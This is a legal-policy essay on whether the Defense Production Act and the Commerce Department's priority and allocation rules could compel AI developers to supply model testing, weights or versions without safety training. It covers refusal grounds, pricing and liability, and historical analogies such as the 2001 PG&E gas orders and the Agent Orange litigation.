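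Current government policy supports arguments on both sides. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools and is meant to widen national security oversight of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That supports the claim that testing serves national defense. But the oversight is voluntary, so a developer could ask why the government now needs compulsion. That argument is stronger politically than legally, because Section 101 lets the president decide what is "necessary or appropriate."

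### Executive Order 14110 and the power to obtain information

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, used the information power in Title VII to make developers report on their training activities, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Mehra, developers had to disclose who owned the weights, which is much less than handing over a copy.

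Rozenshtein thinks the order makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't reach AI at all. The order is not evidence that weights are a material or that testing is a service, because it relied on the information power, which applies to "any person" regardless of those definitions. It also reflects only one administration's view. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, but that did not change the statute, so another president could impose similar reporting.

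The government might also be able to use the Act's information power to test models. Section 705, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect the "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person. A file of weights is arguably property. An inspector would learn almost nothing from reading a trillion numbers, so the government could argue that running a model is the only meaningful way to inspect it.

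Parallel rules at the Department of Agriculture support a broad view of inspection. They extend inspection to "electronically-stored information", according to the eCFR, and allow subpoenas for "physical objects or property". But those rules do not govern AI developers. The Commerce rules describe audits and investigations as examinations of records and information to check compliance with the Act, which does not seem to include testing what a model can do.

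Testing is also harder to justify as an inspection, because an inspection normally looks at what already exists, while a test produces new information and uses the developer's chips. The demand must also be necessary or appropriate to administering or enforcing the Act, which since 2003 has expressly included studies of whether American industry can support national defense. A study of which developers could supply models for cyber defense would qualify, but it is less clear that a study of how a model might help terrorists would.

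Congress also required the president to issue regulations limiting how officials use the power. An official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If one agency had tested a model under a voluntary agreement, the developer could object if a second agency demanded the same tests.

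Under Section 705, a company does not have to produce its records away from the place where it keeps them if it gives the government a copy certified under oath or agrees with the government on what the records contain. This is convenient for most companies, but if weights counted as records, a developer that refused to hand over a copy would have to reach such an agreement or produce the weights wherever the government chose. Hosted tests might be an acceptable compromise, but Section 705 doesn't mention them.

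Unlike Section 101, the information power in Section 705 could outlive a lapse of the Act in December 2026, because its text keeps it in effect for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. However, the U.S. Code also lists Section 705 among the provisions that terminate on the expiry date, so a developer could argue that the power ended then.

### The bill to limit Title I to emergencies

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would add a second test of purpose by limiting Title I to declared disasters and to national or public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service says the bill would also expand the definition of national defense, with more emphasis on public health events.

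These changes would make it easier to show that biological testing served national defense, but they could also make the testing harder to justify, because a public health emergency declared over an existing outbreak would not obviously cover testing a model for its ability to cause a future one.

The emergency requirement may be weaker than it looks, because the president decides whether to declare a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service mentions no exception for routine military purchases, which account for much of the current use of rated orders. If no exception exists, any president would have a strong reason to keep a broadly worded emergency declaration in force, and an agency could try to use it to cover model testing.

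By August 13, 2026, four months after the House committee approved the bill, no senator had introduced a companion bill. The stopgap law that extended the Act to December 11 passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). It left out the bill's conditions, and its only change to the Act was a new expiry date, according to the text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

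## Whether a developer can refuse an order for something it does not sell

The Commerce rules let a company refuse a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". A developer that has only ever sold hosted access could argue that its weights are an item it does not supply. But the Commerce Department can take this defense away.

### The duty to accept and the grounds for refusal

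Section 700.13 of the Commerce rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces with the 2024 amendments, requires a company to accept every rated order it receives, regardless of the orders it has already taken, unless an exception applies. Some exceptions require the company to refuse the order, while others let it choose.

The compulsory refusals all concern timing. A company must reject an order if it cannot deliver by the requested date, or if delivery would interfere with earlier rated orders of equal or higher priority. It must then offer to fill the order on the earliest date it can, and it cannot cite conflicts with unrated orders as an excuse. These refusals only delay an order, and they would rarely help a developer keep its weights because copying a file takes little time. They could postpone a test if the developer had already promised its chips to another rated customer, or if the model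 was still in training.

A company may also choose to refuse in any of five cases, as long as it does not discriminate among customers:

- the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- the order is for an item that the company makes, acquires or provides only for its own use, and the company has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
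- the buyer makes the item or performs the service itself, unless the buyer is the US government;
- filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order issued under the Act, the Selective Service Act or related statutes.

Because of the exemption for the US government, an agency with its own testing laboratory can still order tests from a developer. But if a developer that runs its own data centers passed a rated order for computing power on to a cloud provider, the provider might be able to refuse it on the ground that the developer already performs that service.

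The exception for conflicting rules covers only Commerce rules issued under the Act, so a developer could not use it to refuse an order that would breach a federal privacy law. The Transportation Department's parallel rule, in the eCFR, forbids a company to accept an order if federal law prohibits it from meeting the terms, but the exceptions in Section 700.13 include nothing similar. A developer could still argue that an agency's purchase order cannot authorize it to break another statute. Baker lists the Act's power to override other laws among twelve issues that policymakers should settle.

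A company that refuses must give its reasons in writing by the usual deadline for a reply. For emergency preparedness, the government can set a deadline as short as six hours if a hazard has already occurred, or twelve hours if one is imminent. An agency responding to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could probably use the six-hour deadline. Either deadline would be harder to use for a test of what a future model might do.

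### The two grounds that could protect weights

Whether a developer "supplies" model weights depends on how broadly its product is described. The product could be the model itself, in which case sending a copy of the weights is just another way to deliver it, or it could be only the answers from a model that the developer keeps. Section 700.13 contains no test for choosing between these descriptions. Commercial practice favors the narrower one, because a customer who pays for hosted access has no claim to the weights, and a developer that sold copies would give up most of its control over the product.

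For testing, the wording of the Commerce rules helps the developer. They let a company refuse to provide "a service not performed", which depends on what the company actually does. The parallel Transportation and Agriculture rules, both in the eCFR, let a company refuse only "a service not capable of being performed", so a company that is able to do the work must do it, even if it never has before.

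The government could reply that the two phrases should mean the same thing, because Section 101 calls for a "consistent and unified" system across departments. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security amended other paragraphs of Section 700.13 in 2024, it did not change this phrase. If weights count as goods, the difference would not affect an order for them, because all three departments let a company refuse an order for an "item not supplied".

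The own-use ground for refusing an order seems to fit something like a machine tool that a manufacturer builds for its own factory. A developer could argue that its weights are similar, since it uses them to produce answers and sells only the answers. The government would reply that a model serving millions of customers is not "only" for the developer's own use. But the machine tool also serves customers indirectly, so the developer has a reasonable case, though not an easy one.

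This ground for refusal is narrower if the developer has already sold the item. The Code of Federal Regulations then requires it to accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the portion of production, that it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. A developer that sold one copy of its weights last year would have to accept an order for at least one copy. "Portion of production" means little for a file that the developer can copy at will. It is also unclear whether each new model counts as a new item. If it does, selling last year's model would not oblige the developer to supply this year's.

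A developer that stopped supplying copies could not use the own-use ground until two years after its last sale, at least for the quantity it had sold. The "not supplied" ground has no waiting period, so the developer might rely on that as soon as it withdrew the product. An agency would answer that this reading makes the two-year period pointless.

### What "unless otherwise directed by Commerce" does

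These exceptions apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The Bureau of Industry and Security has authorized five agencies, including the Defense and Homeland Security departments, to put ratings on their orders, but under Section 700.13 only Commerce can lift the exceptions. That would be a small obstacle in an administration determined to get the weights. Commerce can issue formal directives that take preference even over DX orders, and Baker notes that the president's own direction takes legal precedence over an agency's.

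Still, a direction from Commerce can remove an exception that Commerce created, but it cannot expand the power that Congress granted. On the existing-supply reading, Section 101 never allowed the government to demand a new product, so a developer could refuse such an order even after Commerce directed it to accept. On the broad reading, Commerce has been demanding less than the statute allows and may start demanding more.

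Until it does, the exceptions protect the developer on either reading, because courts generally hold agencies to their own published rules. The exceptions are also more than informal guidance, because Congress, in Section 101(d), required agencies with this power to issue rules on how they would use it, in emergencies and at other times.

Rozenshtein thinks the "not supplied" exception partly supports the existing-supply reading, because companies may by default turn down orders for things they don't supply. The words "unless otherwise directed" suggest the opposite, because Commerce probably wouldn't reserve a power to compel new products if it believed it had none. A developer could answer that the phrase applies to all five grounds for refusing an order, so it has a use even if Commerce can never compel a new product. For example, Commerce could make a company sell to a buyer that already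 makes the item. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts have also had to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, so Commerce's view of its own powers would carry limited weight.

Congress has written similar powers into two other statutes in the U.S. Code. One lets the president, in time of war, order ships or war material of a kind "usually produced or capable of being produced" by a company. The other, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, allows orders to anyone operating a plant, mine or other facility "capable of producing" articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission.

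The government could argue that "capable" means the same in Section 101, and so covers more than a company's usual products. A developer could reply that the wartime statute, unlike Section 101, mentions usual products and possible products separately. The other two statutes also refer to being capable of making a thing, while Section 101 refers to being capable of performing a contract. I think the comparison slightly favors the government, because a company can be capable of performing a contract for something it has never sold.

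Neither statute would help much with safety testing. One requires a war, and the other, the Selective Service power, covers articles and materials for the military, not services for Homeland Security. The Commerce rules also implement the Selective Service power, so the Pentagon might cite it in an order for a copy of a model, but the exceptions in Section 700.13 would still apply.

### What developers already supply

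A developer's right to refuse depends heavily on what it has already given the government. Some developers have provided more than hosted access. Anthropic left practical control of its deployed models to the Pentagon and its cloud providers, though this does not show that they could open, copy or retrain the files.

A developer with a deployment like this would struggle to claim that it supplies no copies. It could argue that it licenses copies for customers to run and has never supplied one to take apart. But that is close to an argument about the terms of supply, and the government would say the item is the same. Storing weights on rented servers is different, because the cloud provider is working for the developer and has not ordered a model from it.

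Developers have also given testers access that they do not sell to the public. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have used voluntary agreements to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a broader voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether participating developers have agreed to run tests, provide special versions of their models, or only give early access.

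Voluntary testing could weaken a developer's later refusal. The standard in the Commerce rules is whether a company has "performed" a service, and a developer that runs tests for a government institute has performed one even if nobody paid. The developer might answer that it was collaborating on research, not serving a customer. It could write this into the agreement, but a court would probably give more weight to what the developer did. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to limit voluntary access, which is unfortunate for a government that relies on cooperation.

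### Six orders to one developer

Suppose a developer sells hosted access to its current model. It has let a government institute test earlier models before release, always with the safeguards on, and has never supplied any weights. The Department of Homeland Security sends it six valid DO orders under an approved program for protecting critical infrastructure. Commerce has not directed the developer to accept any of them.

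A developer would have almost no grounds to refuse an order for priority use of its current model. It already sells this service, and Rozenshtein describes the government's power to go to the front of the queue as well established. Only earlier rated orders would justify a later date.

The developer's best ground for refusing hosted testing of a new model before release is that it does not sell access to unreleased models. The department would argue from the earlier tests that the developer performs exactly this service. The department would probably win, though a developer that had never admitted outside testers would have a good case. Winning would not let the department delay the model's release, because a rated order for testing requires the developer only to perform the tests by the agreed date.

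The developer has a better defense if the department wants the safeguards reduced. It has never performed that service for anyone outside the company, and if a version without safety training exists, the developer made it for its own researchers. The department could argue that switching off a filter is a minor change to a service the developer already provides, which is fairly persuasive, but the argument is weaker for a separate version of the model. But if the developer had given such a version to a private evaluator, the department could argue that refusing the government was discrimination among customers.

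An order for a copy of the current model's weights raises both main grounds for refusal. The developer would say that it does not supply weights and that it keeps them for its own use. The department would reply that it is ordering a product already on the market in a different form, and that the developer can clearly make a copy. Unless Commerce directs the developer to accept the order, the developer has the better argument, because the "not supplied" exception depends on what a company supplies, not what it could supply. If Commerce did so, the developer would have to rely on the existing-supply reading of the statute.

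The own-use ground fits the weights of an unreleased model more closely, at least if only the developer's staff use it, because no customer has received even the model's answers. The department's best reply is that a model awaiting release is stock for sale, like a car that has not yet reached the showroom. That reply would not work for a model the developer never intended to sell. The department might instead try to obtain the weights by amending an accepted order for hosted tests, since the Commerce rules do not treat a change in shipping destination as a new order. But moving a test from the developer's servers to the government's would require delivering the weights, which the original order did not include, so the developer could fairly treat the amendment as a new order.

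An order for a retrained model is the easiest to refuse, because the item does not exist yet. The developer could add that it cannot promise a result by a fixed date, though it would then only have to offer a later date. The department's best reply is that it is buying the work of retraining. That reply would be somewhat persuasive if the developer already customizes models for paying clients, but less so if those clients could only adjust a model's style or subject knowledge and the department wanted the model's safety training removed.

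### Retraining and the iPhone cases

In 2015 and 2016, the FBI asked courts to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. Rozenshtein considers these cases the closest analogy to forced retraining. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers.

In the best-known case, the FBI wanted Apple to write software to disable security features on a phone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. A magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on it. In New York, another magistrate judge refused a similar request, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

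The analogy is imperfect mainly because the All Writs Act only fills gaps left by other statutes and does not mention compelling a company to make anything, whereas Section 101 expressly lets the president require companies to perform contracts. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would have a stronger legal case against an AI developer than the FBI had against Apple. Courts applying the All Writs Act also weigh the burden on the company. Section 101 contains no such test, so a developer could not defeat an order merely by showing that retraining would be unreasonably burdensome.

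The facts of the New York case also differ from forced retraining. That phone ran an older operating system, which Apple could get into without writing new software. The judge still refused the order because he found no legal authority for it. The case therefore supports the general point that being able to do something does not create a duty to do it, but it offers little guidance on whether a court would make a company build a new product.

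Rozenshtein still thinks courts may be reluctant to force a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its product, even under a statute that allows compulsion. He also raises a First Amendment objection. If training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove a model's restraints would compel the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends. The objection seems weaker for a model that only government testers would use, since nobody would take its answers for the developer's views.

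## Price, payment and contract terms in a compelled order

A rated order is a purchase, so a developer that has to accept one can expect payment. The Commerce rules tie each order to the terms the company already gives other customers, rather than setting a price. This works well for hosted testing but poorly for weights that nobody has bought.

### The company's regular terms

*Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), section 700.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a supplier to reject a rated order from a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment". The supplier may not charge more for a rated order, or impose different terms, than it would for "comparable unrated orders". The Bureau of Industry and Security left both provisions unchanged in 2024.

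The buyer's protection against higher prices is stronger than the seller's right to insist on its regular terms. Commerce cannot waive the ban on higher prices, because it is also in the Act itself, as the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* shows. The seller's right is one of the exceptions that Commerce can lift.

A published price list, or a usage policy that has applied to every customer for years, is clearly "regularly established", but a condition the developer wrote after the order arrived is not. Many terms are harder to classify because large customers negotiate them. If a developer routinely drops a condition for its biggest clients, an agency could argue that its order is comparable to theirs and ask for the same treatment.

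A developer that accepts an order and then disagrees with the agency over money usually has to keep working. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" until the claim is resolved. Commercial contracts rarely include such a duty, so a developer new to government work might not expect it.

### Usage policies as terms or as part of the product

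In February 2026, the government would probably have called Anthropic's two restrictions contract terms, and Anthropic would have called them part of its product. Under the Commerce rules, the developer has a reason to refuse the order either way. If the restrictions are terms, the buyer is refusing to meet the developer's regular terms of sale, a problem Rozenshtein notes. If they are part of the product, the buyer is ordering an item the developer does not supply. Classifying the restrictions as terms therefore helps the government little until Commerce directs the developer to accept the order. It then helps much more, because the statute gives stronger support for changing the terms on an existing product than for demanding a new one.

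The government could also argue that a usage policy is not a term of sale. On this view, "terms of sale or payment" covers matters such as price, credit and delivery, but not rules about what the customer later does with the software. The wording gives this reading some support, because the non-discrimination provision uses the broader phrase "terms and conditions". The developer would answer that software companies sell licenses, which consist largely of limits on use. That answer is fairly strong for limits in a signed contract, but weaker for a website policy that the developer can rewrite at any time.

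Developers' usage policies commonly forbid customers from asking for help with weapons or hacking, and safety tests for dangerous capabilities consist of such requests. An agency cannot run these tests without violating the policy, so on a literal reading the developer could reject the order. But a developer that already waives the policy for outside evaluators would find it hard to deny the government the same waiver.

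Bans on copying and reverse engineering matter more for weights. Suppose a developer installs models on customers' servers, on condition that nobody extracts, alters or retrains them. An agency could order a copy on those terms and run it. If it wanted to retrain the copy, it would be rejecting a regular term of sale. Security conditions should be easier to settle, since both sides want to prevent theft. They would probably disagree over a clause letting the developer inspect the customer's systems, which an agency with a classified network may be unable to accept.

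Ordinary procurement practice favors the developer on license terms. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long directed agencies to buy commercial software under the license the seller customarily offers the public, if that license complies with federal law and meets the government's needs. These conditions let an agency object to a restriction, but they do not expressly authorize the agency to compel the seller to drop it.

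The Pentagon has usually bargained for wider rights. In August 2025 it published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems. Trope explains that the department needs a license from the developer to maintain, repair and upgrade such a system, and that the rights it usually obtains in technical data do not cover upgrades. The department had learned this from aircraft programs. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reported that missing data rights had limited the military's maintenance plans for the C-17 and the F-22, among others. Section 101 was in force in those years, so the services' lack of these rights is modest evidence that they did not see a rated order as a way to get them.

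### What hosted tests would cost

Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. If an agency ordered ten billion tokens of hosted testing from a developer whose list price was $10 per million tokens, the order would cost $100,000 at that price.

The developer could not add a surcharge for the order being compulsory or for the delays it caused other customers. If it gave a 20 percent discount to commercial customers who bought the same volume, the agency could claim the discount too and pay $80,000 instead of $100,000.

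The developer might argue for a higher price if it also sells a faster service, which moves a customer's requests ahead of others, for $15 per million tokens. A rated order gets priority by law, so the developer could say that the faster service is the comparable one and ask for $150,000. The agency would reply that it needs results by a certain date and does not care how quickly each answer arrives. If the developer could meet that date at its ordinary speed, the agency should win.

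Work by the developer's staff is harder to price. Engineers may need several weeks to turn off filters, prepare a version without safety training and explain odd results, and there may be no list price for this work. The two sides could start from what outside evaluators or corporate clients have paid for similar help, or from the cost of the engineers' time plus a normal profit. These are ordinary contracting problems and are unlikely to determine whether the tests go ahead.

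### What a copy of the weights is worth

If a developer has never sold its weights, there is no regular price or comparable order, so the non-discrimination rule sets no ceiling on the price. But the developer also has no established terms of sale, so it cannot reject the order on the ground that the agency won't meet them.

Several measures could determine the price, and they give very different results. Suppose the model in the example cost $1 billion to develop. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so an agency that offered the cost of producing the copy would pay a few dollars. The developer might ask for the full $1 billion, but that is too much for a single copy because the developer keeps the original and continues to sell access to it.

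A license fee based on use is more sensible. If the agency expected to run ten billion tokens a month for a year, that would cost $1.2 million at the hosted price. The fee should be lower because the agency would supply its own chips and electricity. If those made up half of the hosted price, the fee would be $600,000. But this fee would pay the developer only for lost sales of model output, not for the risk that someone steals the agency's copy or for the right to retrain it.

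The developer's loss is a better measure of that risk, though it is hard to estimate in advance. If the agency keeps the copy secure and deletes it after testing, the developer may lose almost nothing. If the weights leak, competitors could run the model for free, and the developer could lose most of its value. The agency could pay a modest fee and promise to compensate the developer if the weights leak. But the Supreme Court's treatment of indemnities shows that an agency may lack authority to make such an open-ended promise.

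A developer could also name a price so high that it amounted to a refusal. Federal law bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated, so a demand for $1 billion might prevent an agency from proceeding at all. The government would probably call the price a sham and press for delivery before negotiation. The Commerce rules do not settle who would be right.

### The California gas orders of 2001

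The government faced a dispute over payment terms in January 2001, when it made gas suppliers sell to a utility that was close to insolvency. Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) was buying electricity for far more than California let it charge customers, and its debts had reached $6.6 billion. Its gas business could recover its costs, but suppliers feared the whole company would fail. Some stopped deliveries, which removed about a quarter of PG&E's regular gas supply for January. Others demanded prepayment or a third-party guarantee, and PG&E could provide neither.

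On January 19, 2001, President Clinton's last full day in office, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered 27 suppliers to keep selling gas to PG&E, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *In final act, Richardson orders gas for PG&E* (2001). The order covered only companies that had supplied PG&E in the previous 30 days. They had to sell on terms consistent with their contracts from that period, and the secretary would set the terms if the two sides could not agree. The order excluded prepayment, accelerated payment and other "extraordinary payment terms", so PG&E could keep paying on the 25th of the month after delivery. The Bush administration extended the order into early February.

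Senator Phil Gramm, who chaired the banking committee, objected that the government had forced companies to sell at a price they would never have accepted, with no guarantee of payment. Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's acting general counsel, replied that the order kept the suppliers' recent contract prices. The exchange is in the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs' *The California Energy Crisis and Use of the Defense Production Act* (2002), the record of a hearing the previous February. Fygi conceded that some contracts might have let suppliers demand faster payment when PG&E's credit worsened, in which case the order took away a protection they had bargained for.

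Fygi told a House subcommittee in June 2001 that PG&E had paid every supplier named in the orders in full and on schedule (*Statement of Eric J. Fygi*, 2001). The suppliers' fear of not being paid was still reasonable, since PG&E had filed for bankruptcy that April. When the orders expired, at least two suppliers stopped deliveries, and one of them sued for payment for its January gas (Oil & Gas Journal, *With gas supply halted, Pacific Gas & Electric warns of 'serious' shortage*, 2001). By then, California regulators had addressed the underlying problem by letting PG&E pledge money its customers owed as collateral for gas (Los Angeles Times, *PG&E Ability to Buy Natural Gas Eased*).

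The orders rested on two laws, so they don't show that Section 101 alone lets the government dictate terms. The Energy Department used the Defense Production Act to compel the sales. The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 separately let the government specify "terms and conditions", including "fair and equitable prices", in a gas emergency. Fygi told the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs that any authority to set prices would have come from the 1978 law. He also did not think the Defense Production Act allowed the government to roll prices back to an earlier level. An agency ordering an AI model would have no equivalent of the 1978 law.

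The 2001 method would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted in February 2026. Applied to Anthropic, it would have kept the terms of the previous 30 days in place, including the two restrictions, which the Pentagon had originally accepted. The Commerce rule on allocation orders, *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also relies on earlier terms, since it bars a company from imposing terms that differ from those it used before it received the order.

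If a developer has never delivered its weights, there would be no recent terms to freeze. A more basic difficulty is that Section 101(a) may not cover such weights at all. In written answers, Fygi maintained that the section covers new orders as well as existing contracts, but added that its structure suggests a supplier already "in the regular commercial business" of selling the material. His answer supports the existing-supply reading, even though he was a government lawyer defending a compulsory order. However, he was writing about gas, and his answer does not bind later administrations.

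Credit risk could also arise in AI testing, because both agencies and contractors place rated orders. A small testing company with a government contract might send a developer a rated order for a large amount of model access. If the developer normally requires new customers to prepay, it could require the testing company to do so, unless Commerce directed otherwise.

### Weights as property

Gramm asked whether taxpayers would have owed the suppliers money if PG&E had defaulted. Fygi called this "a legitimate issue" and said the answer would depend on the facts. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and a developer that thought it had been paid too little for its weights could claim more under it.

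The main precedent on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data that it had spent more than $23.6 million producing. Congress then let the agency use the data when considering competitors' applications, and disclose some of it to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets to the extent that state law recognizes them as property. Model weights that a developer guards closely and earns money from seem to qualify easily for this protection.

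Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the government had promised. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for the period before 1972, because the law gave no such guarantee, or for the period after 1978, because it knew the conditions when it submitted its data.

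Monsanto had submitted its data voluntarily in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, so a developer under compulsion has a better case in that respect. A developer that hands over weights under a voluntary testing agreement is in much the same position as Monsanto and would be wise to get a written promise limiting what the government may do with the copy.

Even a successful claim might bring in little money. The U.S. Supreme Court referred to compensation for the loss in market value of Monsanto's data, and a copy of the weights that stays secret on a government network may not reduce their value much. Monsanto had spent $23.6 million producing the data, but the Court did not say that the company should get that money back.

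The timing of compensation claims also favors the government. The Court overturned an injunction against the agency because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterward under the Tucker Act, which allows certain money claims against the United States. By the same reasoning, a developer that objected only to the price would probably have to deliver the weights first and sue later. It could stop delivery only by showing that the order itself was unlawful.

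### Losses and lawsuits after delivery

Section 707 may protect a developer from lawsuits other than those by delayed customers. It covers damages and penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But the Department of Justice argued in a 1990s Supreme Court brief that Section 707 protects companies only against claims by customers whose orders the government's work displaced or delayed.

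On that view, a developer's business partners could bring claims against it. For example, if the developer had promised a cloud company that nobody else would ever hold a copy of its weights, and then gave the government a copy under a rated order, the cloud company could sue for breach of contract. The developer would cite the words "directly or indirectly" in its defense, and the cloud company would answer that the order had not delayed any work the developer was doing for it.

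The Department of Justice filed that brief in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), a U.S. Supreme Court case that shows how badly compelled work can turn out for a supplier. In the 1960s the government bought the herbicide Agent Orange from several chemical companies under the Act, at fixed prices and to a formula the military prescribed. One of them, Wm. T. Thompson Company, at first declined to bid, but the government compelled it to produce the herbicide under threat of civil and criminal fines and partly took over its processing facilities.

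Vietnam veterans sued the manufacturers, alleging that a toxic byproduct had harmed their health. The companies settled in 1984 for $180 million. Thompson's share was about $3.1 million, and that of Hercules, another supplier, about $18.8 million. The two companies had also spent more than $9 million combined on their defense, and they asked the government to reimburse them.

The Court refused, six to two. Thompson argued that the government implicitly agrees to cover a company's losses when it forces the company to make a hazardous product and knows more about the hazard than the company does. The majority replied that an implied agreement still requires both sides to have agreed in fact. It doubted that any contracting official would have agreed, because the law bars officials from promising money beyond existing appropriations. Section 707 gave Thompson no right to reimbursement either,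 since it only provides companies with a defense. Thompson had dropped a Fifth Amendment claim earlier in the case, so the Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires compensation for such losses.

The developer's position could be similar if thieves stole the government's copy of a model and used it in a cyberattack. The victims might sue the developer, which could not assume that the government would pay. The developer might be able to use the government contractor defense, which protects a company that follows the government's specifications and warns the government of dangers the government doesn't already know about. That defense would fit best if the government had specified a version without safety training and the developer had warned in writing of what that version could do. It would fit less well if the stolen copy were the ordinary model, because the developer designed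 that model itself.

A developer would be safest getting an express promise of indemnity before delivery. Congress has authorized such promises for certain contractors, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated those detailed rules as a reason not to infer an unstated promise. If the developer's standard contract already requires customers to cover losses from misuse, the developer could argue that an agency without authority to cover them is "unable" to meet its regular terms. That would be a good reason to refuse the order, unless the developer had already sold to other agencies without the clause or Commerce directed it to accept the order.

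## Allocations: directing supply instead of placing an order

If a developer had good grounds to refuse a rated order for its weights, the government could instead use its power to allocate, which is also in Section 101(a). An allocation needs no contract, and the government need not be the buyer. The government tells a company how to divide or use what it has, "upon such conditions" as the president thinks national defense requires.

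### Why the broad reading relies on allocation

The power to require acceptance applies only to contracts or orders, and exists "for the purpose of assuring" their priority. The allocation clause has neither limit. A government lawyer worried that a court would read the acceptance power narrowly would therefore prefer to call a demand for weights an allocation.

The Commerce rules make that choice more attractive. A supplier can normally reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. *Allocation Actions*, the eCFR's July 2026 text of the Commerce Department's allocation rules, includes neither ground and requires a company to "accept and comply with every allocation order received". A company is excused only if it is unable to comply fully, and it must then tell the department immediately, explain why, and do as much as it can until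 the department changes or cancels the order. This excuse would not protect a developer's weights, because the developer can easily copy the file.

An agency that wants to override a developer's usage policy could also cite the words "upon such conditions." But those words could refer only to conditions on who receives a scarce good and how they use it, which would not let the government rewrite every term of a sale.

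A wartime case gives some support to a broad view of the allocation power. In *L. P. Steuart & Bro., Inc. v. Bowles* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president's power to "allocate" under the Second War Powers Act of 1942 included withholding rationed goods from retailers who had acquired and distributed them in violation of the rationing rules.

That decision suggests an indirect route to weights. If AI chips were in short supply, the government could ration them and supply only developers that agreed to hand over a copy of their models. But the case supports this route only weakly, because the retailers had broken rules about the same goods the government then withheld, whereas a developer that refused to share its weights would not be misusing chips.

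### When the Commerce Department may allocate

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote most of the current allocation rules in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), after Congress required such standards in 2009. The rules allow allocation when the supply of something is too small to meet defense needs through rated orders, or when rated orders would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to civilian supplies. The Commerce Department may not ration goods at the retail level. It must spread allocation orders equitably among suppliers, and may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

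Before acting, the department must prepare a plan that includes:

- the written finding that the program supported is necessary or appropriate for national defense;
- the events that made allocation necessary, and its objective;
- what the department will allocate, and which companies it will come from;
- the quantities or percentages, the dates, and how the allocation fits with existing rated and unrated orders;
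- the likely effect on the civilian market, and any steps to reduce it.

The order must describe the required action in detail and give start and end dates. The department can send it to a company or publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A published order can bind a class of companies, such as every cloud provider with more than a certain number of AI chips.

A demand for weights would have trouble meeting the requirement of insufficient supply. The government could argue that it needs one copy and that its rated order produced none. The developer would reply that it could make another copy in minutes, so its refusal did not show a shortage. The developer could also argue that the department had not exhausted the priority power. The department can direct a company to accept a rated order for an item the company does not supply, and until it had tried this,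 it could hardly say that rated orders had failed.

The government must also treat suppliers equitably, so a developer singled out by an order could complain that its competitors had given up nothing. The government could answer that each model is a different product with only one supplier. It could instead order every leading developer to hand over its weights, but that would look more like regulating an industry.

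### Set-asides, directives and allotments

The eCFR lists three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. For example, the Commerce Department could tell a cloud company to hold 2,000 AI chips from January 1 to March 31, 2027, for tests that the Department of Homeland Security expected to order. If the chips normally rented for $2 an hour each and nobody used them, the company could lose about $8.6 million in revenue. The allocation rules do not specify who, if anyone, would pay for the idle time.

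A directive requires a company to do something or stop doing it. It can reduce production of an item, prohibit a particular use of materials or facilities, or divert them from one purpose to another. The Commerce Department could direct a developer to take 1,000 chips off training for two weeks and use them to test a model's ability to attack power-grid software. The department might also try to stop a training run by prohibiting that use of the chips, but this would be much closer to regulation than procurement.

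An allotment caps the quantity of something that can go to a specific defense use. The department could allot government testing contractors up to 500,000 chip-hours in a quarter and let them divide the time among models.

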